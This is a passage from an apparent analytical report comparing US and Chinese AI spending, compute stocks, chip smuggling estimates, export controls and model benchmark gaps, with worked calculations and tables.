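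Amazon and Google have a similar arrangement with Anthropic, which buys cloud services from both of its investors. ProMarket explains that the investment returns to them as revenue, and that any rise in the value of their Anthropic shares adds to their profits. Cloud revenue and company profits are therefore poor measures of new money going into AI. In December 2025 an analyst at UBS Securities saw no sign of circular financing among Chinese internet companies, according to Yicai Global. If that is right, this kind of double counting inflates American totals more than Chinese ones.

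The simplest remedy is to count money at only one point in the chain. In the example above, counting it at the end gives $50 for chips, $30 for laboratory staff and $20 for the cloud company's other costs and profit, which adds up to the original $100. An analyst who counts chips when a company buys them must also leave out their later depreciation, as the OECD does for research equipment.

Adding guidance fund totals to private investment could also count some money twice, because state-backed and private investors can join the same funding round. The robot maker Unitree, for example, raised nearly 1 billion yuan from Shenzhen Capital Group and another state-backed fund, alongside private investors such as Meituan, according to Wang. As a rough guide to the size of this problem, Beraja and colleagues found that AI firms that had taken money from both state and private funds made up 52 per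 cent of the guidance funds' portfolio.

Central governments also pass money to provinces, which then report it in their own budgets. The OECD tells statisticians to remove such transfers from the provincial figures if they have already counted them centrally. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. The sellers use that revenue to pay staff and buy equipment, so adding the purchases to the sellers' own spending also counts the money twice.

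Research budgets and guidance funds are likely to overlap less. Under the OECD's rules, a government that buys shares in a company does not count the money as research funding, because it receives an asset in return. If a country follows those rules, an analyst can add its guidance fund investment to its research budget without counting the share purchases twice.

### Exchange rates and prices

A dollar bought about 7.12 yuan on currency markets in October 2025, according to CEIC's *China Exchange Rate against USD*. But many things are cheaper in China. Purchasing power parity (PPP) accounts for this by basing the conversion rate on what money buys in each country. HistorySaid's *China Average PPP Conversion Factor 1990-2025* gives 3.40 yuan to the dollar for 2025. Using PPP instead of the market rate therefore multiplies the dollar value of Chinese spending by 2.09.

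Converting currencies at purchasing power parity (PPP) instead of market exchange rates can reverse a ranking. Ostertag (2026), in *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment*, reports that at PPP China spent $1.03 trillion on R&D of all kinds in 2024, slightly more than the $1.01 trillion the United States spent. At market rates, China's total was about half of America's.

PPP rates cover an economy's whole output, including haircuts and housing, so they fit AI badly. The OECD (2026) generally prefers PPP for comparing research spending, but warns that the available rates are designed for GDP and that later price surveys may change them significantly. The National Science Board's *Comparing International R&D Expenditures* (2018) describes the lack of R&D-specific exchange rates as an obstacle to comparisons. The *Technical Appendix* from NCSES, the US government's science statistics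 agency, cites a study of manufacturers in six industrialised countries, not including China, in which research-specific rates gave substantially different results.

AI spending really needs at least two rates. Engineers and construction cost less in China, but imported chips cost at least as much as in the United States, and export restrictions can make them dearer. The American value of $1 of Chinese spending, converted at the market rate, is roughly:

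chip share ÷ relative chip price + remaining share × 2.09

Goldman Sachs estimates that chips take between half and three quarters of Chinese cloud companies' spending. If they take half and cost the same as in America, each dollar of Chinese spending adjusts to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.09, or $1.55. If they take three quarters and cost twice as much as in America, it adjusts to 0.75 ÷ 2 + 0.25 × 2.09, or $0.90. The adjustment can therefore make Chinese spending look larger or smaller. DeepSeek's data labelling costs suggest that 2.09 may be too high even for staff.

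Market exchange rates are better for converting a headline figure that consists mainly of chips, and purchasing power parity (PPP) is better for wages and buildings. Converting all spending at PPP would be correct only if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia chips at half price.

Price changes can also make spending a poor guide to how much equipment a country is adding. BOFIT reports that the value of China's chip imports rose by 58 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, while the volume of integrated circuits rose by about 8 per cent. The average price therefore rose by about 46 per cent, though some of this may reflect a shift to more advanced chips.

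The exchange rate should come from the same year as the spending. Rhodium Group's growth rate implies that China spent 459 billion yuan in 2025. That is $68 billion at the exchange rate Rhodium uses for 2026, but $64 billion at the October 2025 rate.

### A worked estimate for 2025

The estimate starts with Quid's private investment figures for 2025 and adds the guidance funds' $184 billion, which covers 2000 to mid-2023.

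Spreading the $184 billion over the whole period gives just under $8 billion a year. But the funds' AI investment grew steadily from 2015, so most of the money probably came after 2014. Placing all of it between the start of 2015 and the middle of 2023, a period of 8.5 years, gives about $22 billion a year. If the funds invested at that rate in 2025, the calculation is:

China: $12.4 billion + $21.6 billion = $34.0 billion

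Ratio: $285.9 billion ÷ $34.0 billion = 8.4

The correction reduces the ratio from 23:1 to roughly 8:1. In the table, one assumption changes at a time and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

| Assumption | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment only | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Main estimate | $285.9 billion | $34.0 billion | 8.4 to 1 |
| Guidance fund money spread evenly from 2000 | $285.9 billion | $20.2 billion | 14 to 1 |
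| Guidance fund investment grew in a straight line from zero in 2015, then levelled off | $285.9 billion | $55.7 billion | 5.1 to 1 |
| Half of the guidance fund money never reached companies | $285.9 billion | $23.2 billion | 12 to 1 |
| Quid already counts 52% of the guidance fund money | $285.9 billion | $22.8 billion | 13 to 1 |
| Chinese private investment was $25 billion | $285.9 billion | $46.6 billion | 6.1 to 1 |
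| American total includes federal AI awards (2024 level) | $291.8 billion | $34.0 billion | 8.6 to 1 |
| All Chinese money converted at PPP | $285.9 billion | $71.2 billion | 4.0 to 1 |

The timing of the guidance fund investment is one of the largest uncertainties. If investment grew steadily, it was well above the average in 2023, and straight-line growth from zero would put it at twice the average, or $43 billion. But governments set up only about 115 new funds a year from 2019, down from 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, so the growth may not have continued.

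The assumption that half of the money never reached companies is only an illustration, but it is not extreme given the doubts about how much investors had paid in. Quid's narrower definition of AI would reduce the sum further.

Several assumptions could be wrong at once. If half of the money never arrived and Quid already counts 52 per cent of the rest, the ratio is 16 to 1. If guidance fund investment reached $43 billion a year and Chinese private investment was $25 billion, the ratio is about 4 to 1. A fair summary at market exchange rates is therefore about 8 to 1, and probably between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. Federal spending hardly changes this estimate.

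### A separate estimate from capital expenditure

The worked estimate leaves out most of what established technology companies spend from their own money. Capital expenditure covers much of that spending, so it is a useful second comparison.

Capital Group, cited by Lee, estimates 2025 spending at $425 billion for major American technology companies and $57 billion for Chinese ones. *China catching up with US in AI spending, Jefferies says* (2025) reports that four Chinese cloud companies spent about $45 billion over twelve months, compared with $291 billion for the largest American ones. Bank of America's broader forecast for China in 2025, reported by Fintech News Hong Kong, is 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion). The upper figure is one fifth of the annual American spending that the consultancy Bain expects, according to The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*.

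| Estimate | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America for China, Bain for the United States | about $490 billion | $98 billion | 5 to 1 |
| Jefferies, twelve months to mid-2025 | $291 billion | $45 billion | 6.5 to 1 |
| Capital Group, 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 to 1 |
| UBS, 2025 | about $570 billion (worked back from the ratio) | $56.6 billion | 10 to 1 |

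The 5 to 1 ratio probably overstates China's relative spending. Bank of America's forecast includes as much as 400 billion yuan of government investment, more than half of the total. That would leave as little as 200 to 300 billion yuan from Chinese companies, less than the other estimates. The ratio also combines figures from two firms, and Bain's may not be for 2025.

UBS and Capital Group give almost the same figure for China's spending. Their ratios of American to Chinese spending differ because UBS's implies about $140 billion more American spending, perhaps because it counts more companies. The two estimates for China that include telecom operators are also close, at 490 billion yuan in the Renmin University forecast cited by China Banking News and 459 billion yuan from Rhodium's growth rate. The Chinese figures are therefore fairly solid, and a ratio between 5 to 1 and about 7 to 1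 is reasonable for comparable groups of companies. A broader American total could raise the ratio to 10 to 1.

Adding capital expenditure to the worked estimate would be a mistake, because capital expenditure is one use of the money that private investment provides. Laboratories spend some of the investment they raise on renting computing power, which capital expenditure pays to build. Some data centre companies also raise money privately and spend it on construction, so the same dollars could appear directly in both totals.

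The size of this overlap is unknown. OpenAI's $16.3 billion of computing costs in 2025 was less than 6 per cent of American private investment, but many other companies rent computing power or build data centres. Adding Capital Group's figures to Quid's gives $711 billion for the United States and $69 billion for China, a ratio of about 10 to 1. This combined ratio adds no information about relative strength, because it always falls between the two original ratios, 7.5 and 23.

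An analyst could build a combined total by starting with capital expenditure on AI, then adding what laboratories and technology companies spend on AI staff, data and electricity. The total would exclude investment rounds and payments for rented computing power. Few companies publish the necessary figures, so reporting the two estimates separately is usually better.

### Missing money on both sides

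Guidance funds are the best-known omission from private investment data, but the data also omit most of what Google, Meta and other large American companies spend. Correcting only the Chinese total would therefore skew the comparison. Suppose an analyst adds $22 billion of guidance fund money to China's private investment and $100 billion of companies' own spending to America's. The ratio of American to Chinese spending falls from 23:1 to 11:1, but the gap grows from $274 billion to $352 billion.

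A correction lowers the American-to-Chinese ratio if it adds less than $23 to the American total for each dollar it adds to the Chinese total. It widens the gap in dollars if it adds more than $1, so any amount between $1 and $23 does both.

The same thing can happen over time. Capital Group expects capital expenditure in 2026 to reach $791 billion in the United States and $118 billion in China. American spending would grow by 86 per cent and Chinese spending by 107 per cent, so the ratio would fall from 7.5:1 to 6.7:1. But the gap would grow from $368 billion to $673 billion. If American spending then rose by another 10 per cent, Chinese spending would have to rise by more than 67 per cent to narrow the gap.

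Headlines that China is "catching up" and that it is "falling further behind" can therefore both be accurate. A careful comparison gives both the ratio, which describes relative effort, and the gap, which describes how much more one country can buy.

### Signs of a bad total

Some errors are visible without access to the underlying data:

- The total has no dates. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) reports an estimate by the Chinese investment bank CICC that private and state spending on AI came to $563 billion in the United States and $165 billion in China "in recent years". The ratio is 3.4 to 1, but nobody can convert it to a yearly flow without knowing which years it covers. The same CICC note puts venture capital in 2025 at $175 billion and $6 billion, or 29 to 1.
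- An important company is missing. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* describes a comparison in which the American lead in capital expenditure grew from 6 to 1 in 2020 to 10 to 1 in 2024. The Chinese list includes the food delivery company Meituan and the games company NetEase, but not ByteDance.
- Two figures for the same Chinese spending differ by a factor of about two. One of them may use PPP and the other the market exchange rate.
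- The payer could not afford the sum in the stated year. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle is more than seven times the $40 billion it raised in its record round of 2025, and payments run over five years from 2027.
- The ratio has a decimal place but no range. Stanford HAI gives the gap in private investment as 23.1 times, which is correct arithmetic for Quid's data but far too precise for a comparison of national spending.

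## Measuring the computing power a country can use

The estimates of national AI spending in 2025 ranged from 4:1 to 16:1 in America's favour. Counting chips avoids some of the problems behind that range. It requires no currency conversion, and a chip counts the same whether a venture capital fund, a state bank or an advertising business paid for it. Chip counts are also closer to capability, because a laboratory must turn its money into computing power, or compute, before it can train a model. More compute allows larger training runs, more experiments and more users.

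Some analysts expect compute to matter more as AI improves. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the main American advantage is total compute, which could let the United States run ten times as many AI "workers" even if Chinese models were equally good. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that once AI systems do research, extra compute would provide extra researchers. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies compete with one another.

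### From chips to a compute stock

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the revenue of chip makers such as Nvidia, works out how many chips they delivered, and divides these among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then converts every type of chip into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each can perform per second. For each type of chip, the general formula is:

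compute stock = (chips delivered − chips retired) × performance relative to an H100

Epoch repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, then reports the median and a range that covers 90 per cent of the results. The figures slightly overstate installed computing power, because Nvidia may record a sale when chips reach a server assembler, and installation can take months.

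Retiring old chips makes little difference so far. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips installed more than three years ago make up less than 3 per cent of today's stock. Growth may be slowing, since Epoch AI reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even at that pace, the older chips would make up only about 6 per cent of the stock.

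Suppose a company buys 100,000 H100s and 100,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips, then scraps 20,000 of the H100s. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI rates the 950DT at about half an H100, so the company's stock is:

80,000 × 1 + 100,000 × 0.5 = 130,000 H100-equivalents

This number measures only peak calculating speed. A comparison with Nvidia's newer B300 shows how much the choice of measure matters. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory.

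| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit calculations | 13.5 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second | 4 terabytes per second | 2 times |
| Price | about $40,000 | about $20,000 (assumed) | |
| Peak speed per dollar | 0.34 teraflops | 0.10 teraflops | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes per second | 0.2 gigabytes per second | none |

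Reading a long prompt takes mostly calculation, so the B300's advantage there is large. Writing an answer requires the model to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth often determines the speed. Liang Wenfeng's reported estimate that four Huawei 950s match one Nvidia GB300 falls between the two extremes. Huawei also sells the 950PR, a version with the same processor but only 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Both versions count the same in H100-equivalents.

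Networking matters because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's leading chip in 2025. On that basis, a CloudMatrix of 910Cs has about 1.8 times the rated computing power of a 72-chip system of B200s, though it needs more than five times as many chips. Nvidia's software is also more mature and uses more of each chip's rated capacity, so the real performance gap between the two companies' chips is probably wider than the gap in their specifications.

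Counting chips can also exaggerate growth in computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. About 1.07 million of them are 950s, each rated at roughly half an H100, which implies that each of the 430,000 older 910Cs is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100. Huawei gave the 950 a smaller processor, probably because small pieces of silicon are less likely to contain a defect. Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, so the forecast implies that the number of chips will grow by 88 per cent. If most of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, total rated compute will grow by only about 40 per cent.

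### Current estimates by country

Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China. Yam News (2026) explains that the method works because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so most shipments start there. It adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, so the average chip in China is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

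Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in China's stock. The ownership data exclude smuggled chips, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts them at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The report equates 300,000 H100-equivalents with about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made, and 660,000 with about 3 per cent of the world's stock. China therefore had about 1.2 million from legal sources, out of some 22 million worldwide:

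1.2 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.9 million H100-equivalents

Depending on the amount of smuggling, China's total could be anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. An earlier Epoch estimate, cited by Yam News, gave the United States about 75 per cent of leading AI compute at the end of 2025, or some 16.5 million H100-equivalents. On these figures, the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China, though uncertainty about smuggling alone means it could be anywhere from 6 to 11 times as much.

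Official Chinese figures are a useful check on the legal part. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China announced 788 exaflops of AI compute at 16-bit precision in June 2025, and that the market research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. An H100 provides about one petaflop at that precision, so IDC's figure equals roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. This is close to the 1.2 million implied by Epoch's data, although the two counts may not cover the same chips.

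Measuring large computing clusters gives China a bigger share. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in the clusters it knew of and China had 15 per cent, while Germany, Japan and France had become marginal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that these data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China publishes so little. But the data also miss many American clusters, so the estimate of China's share could be too high or too low.

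| What the estimate compares | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known large clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Compute produced since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Stock at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | 16.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.2 million | 14 to 1 |
| Stock at the end of 2025, with smuggled chips | 16.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.9 million | 9 to 1 |

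Parrack also puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. That is a reasonable central figure for chips the two countries own, and it is much closer to the capital expenditure ratio than to the 23 to 1 private investment ratio.

The gap between the largest single sites is wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A country with many medium-sized sites can serve users as well as one with a few very large ones, but will find it harder to train the largest models.

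### Why data-centre power is a poor substitute

The International Energy Agency counts 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that store photographs, run websites and process bank payments.

By a rough calculation, only about a seventh of China's 28 gigawatts of capacity is for AI. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents would use 4 gigawatts. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice as much as its chips, or up to about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. America's 16.5 million H100-equivalents would therefore need at most 23 gigawatts, somewhat under half of the American total. The actual figure is lower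 because newer chips do more work per watt.

Electricity supply may later become a better indicator of how much computing power a country can use. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months, and that one machine could need 9 gigawatts by 2030. They expect power to be the main limit on further growth. A country with spare electricity would then have an advantage, but only if it could get the chips.

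### Who can use the chips

The company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it, even within one country. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of their data centres are abroad.

Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, which lets them use hardware they cannot legally import. Such renting was still legal in August 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how an American agency began mapping the practice after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. By early November, Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).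 An analyst who adds rented chips to China's total should subtract them from the owning country's total to avoid counting them twice.

Computing power can also help Chinese AI when no Chinese company is renting it. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points out that the cloud infrastructure behind America's lead also gives Chinese models a way to spread. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on American chips. This extends the reach of Chinese companies but does not help them train their next model.

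Reports have put utilisation at some Chinese sites at 20 to 30 per cent. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that runs a quarter of the time does the work of 25,000 running constantly. Applying that rate to China's whole stock would be wrong, because companies such as Tencent have been short of chips. The underused sites probably have the wrong chips, or too few in one place, for the developers who most need computing power. Even a busy chip reaches only part of its peak speed, so an analyst needs to know whether "utilisation" means the share of time a chip is working or the share of its rated performance it delivers.

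A country's developers must also divide their compute between training models and serving users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* tracks how much the leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). Google and Meta also use much of their compute for search and advertising. A company with hundreds of millions of users may have less compute left for research than a smaller rival with fewer chips. National chip totals don't show this division, so they are a better measure of what a country could train than of what it is training.

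### How analysts estimate smuggling

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Another 111,000 come from reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000. Epoch reduces the total to allow for errors in the allegations, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

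The other method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds chips that bypass these sellers. Its median estimate is 700,000 chips. Combining the two methods gives the figure of 660,000.

Earlier estimates are similar but not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch's grey market calculation also builds on it.

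Trade records provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Legal shipments through a third country could explain part of the gap.

In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point to a far larger mismatch, with China reporting 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of this has an innocent cause, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the price per unit of compute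 in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

They also conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the data centre's other power use, that is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or more if many of the chips are newer. This estimate is above Epoch's median but within its range, and it covers most of a year more than Epoch's does.

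### Export controls before November 2026

The United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019 and exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, then tightened the chip rules a year later. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed within the limits. Between 2024 and April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion of one such chip, the H20, but these imports added only about 220,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, according to Epoch AI.

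China paid about $82,000 for each H100-equivalent, compared with about $18,000 at the manufacturer's prices in the Supermicro case. The H20's fast memory made it more useful for serving users than its rating suggests, but a dollar spent on H20s still bought less than a quarter as much rated compute as a dollar spent on unrestricted chips.

In April 2025 the American government required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports. These limits helped Huawei overtake Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The comparison uses rated performance and leaves out smuggled chips, most of them Nvidia's. More than $1 billion of banned chips reportedly entered China in the three months after the April restriction.

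The United States then loosened its policy again and allowed licensed exports of the H200. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says this chip exceeds the usual performance limit almost tenfold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make at home until at least 2028. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so three million would also exceed China's whole stock at the end of 2025. It is unclear how many have arrived.

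### The rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a new rule on 19 November 2026. Earlier controls applied mainly to where a chip went, so a Chinese company could legally use one in Malaysia over the internet. BIS (2026) describes the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with that of physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

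- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to accept advanced orders from designers that the American government has not approved.

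The rule soon affected the rental market. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of the compute broker Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centres are "trying to broker it into the US". If they succeed, the gap will widen, because American developers will gain the compute that Chinese developers lose. But according to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

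Chinese start-ups reported problems within two weeks of the rule. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Moonshot warned that without overseas compute, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. The rule is unlikely to be the only cause of Zhipu's delay, since Nvidia was already limiting Chinese tenants and large training runs take months to plan. Moonshot's warning is a forecast, and the company has an interest in looser rules, but if the forecast proves accurate, it will be unusually direct evidence that compute limits the pace of Chinese model development.

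The larger companies were calmer. Ganglani reports that Tencent expected no effect on its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's own T-Head chips could already train very large models, but production would not increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. He expected cloud growth to slow to between 30 and 45 per cent until then. Both companies had reasons to reassure investors, so their admissions of delay are better evidence than their optimistic statements.

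Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to unnamed sources in the same report on the companies' budgets. Sources also expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow because domestic factories cannot meet demand, so Rhodium's September forecast of 39 per cent growth in 2027 may be too high.

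### What Chinese chip makers can supply

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Two disadvantages multiply:

Number of chips: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 4

Compute per chip: 3.9 ÷ 0.59 H100-equivalents ≈ 6.6

Combined: 4 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Huawei's share would reach only 6 per cent even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. These figures understate China's total output because they leave out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, Enflame and T-Head. Some other comparisons are too pessimistic. A hundred times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output would be almost four times what Nvidia will ship in 2026, yet the Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase in production would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

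Memory is the immediate limit on China's production of AI chips. The best ones need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and China makes little of it. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and 750,000 are the 950PR, which uses a slower kind. Only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

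After that, the weakness of each chip should matter more than memory. Export controls keep advanced manufacturing machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei plans to compensate by using more silicon in each chip and, from 2030, by stacking processors vertically, which Nvidia expects to do in 2028. Epoch concludes that Huawei will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

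In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how the compute gap between the United States and China could change under two American policies. It measures the gap as the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute Chinese companies can use, including chips abroad.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030, China expands chip production quickly | Ratio in 2030, slow expansion |
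|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent from American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 exports | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would double the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6:1 to 12:1. If the American stock were the same in both cases, smuggling, overseas rental and H200 imports would supply about half of the compute that Chinese companies have without strict enforcement. Rhodium Group considers a mixture of the two policies most likely. By 2030, how fast China expands its own chip production could matter more than either policy. Based on Epoch's analysis of memory and manufacturing, slow expansion looks more likely.

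## Comparing countries by the performance of their models

Money and chips only make good models possible. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules, measure how good the finished models are, so they are the best indication of which country is ahead. They can still mislead badly: in spring 2026, one Chinese model was about two months behind American models by one measure and eight months behind by another. The most quoted figure, the AI Index's 2.7 per cent gap between American and Chinese models, is almost meaningless.

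### The 2.7 per cent gap

The figure comes from Arena, a website that shows users two answers to their question from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The percentage appears to be:

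(1,503 − 1,464) ÷ 1,464 = 39 ÷ 1,464 = 2.7%

Dividing by the American rating gives 2.6 per cent instead. Stanford HAI does not always divide by the same rating. Its report gives the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one as 3.3 per cent in one place, which is the gap divided by the higher rating, and as 3.4 per cent in another, which is the gap divided by the lower rating.

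Neither choice is right, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions about users' votes would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would grow to 8.4 per cent. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning, and the Elo formula from chess supplies it. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, and a tie counts as half a win, then:

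A's share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

For a 39-point lead, 10^(−39 ÷ 400) is 0.80, and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.80) is about 0.56, so users would prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56 per cent of comparisons.

Nearly all gaps on Arena look small when expressed as win rates. The top 15 models spanned about 46 points, so the first would beat the fifteenth only 57 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led in May 2023 with 1,322 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 would win only 74 per cent of comparisons against it. The top American rating rose by 181 points over almost three years, or 5.3 a month. At that pace, the 39-point American lead equals about seven months of progress. The top rating rose faster after February 2025, by 7.5 points a month, which would make the lead about five months. These conversions assume steady progress and comparable ratings over time, but they make the American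 lead look much less "erased" than the win rate does.

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7 per cent gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023. The 2023 gaps are differences between benchmark scores, while the 2.7 per cent is measured on a different scale, so the apparent narrowing is partly due to the change of scale.

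### Measuring the gap in months

Capability lag is a better unit. It measures how long ago the leader's models reached the level that the follower's best model has now:

lag = date of comparison − date when a leading model first reached the same score

The calculation doesn't depend on where a scale starts or how far apart its points are, as long as the scale ranks the models correctly. A small difference in points can mean a long lag. When the research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. But GPT-4o was seven months old by then, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, puts V3 almost ten months behind.

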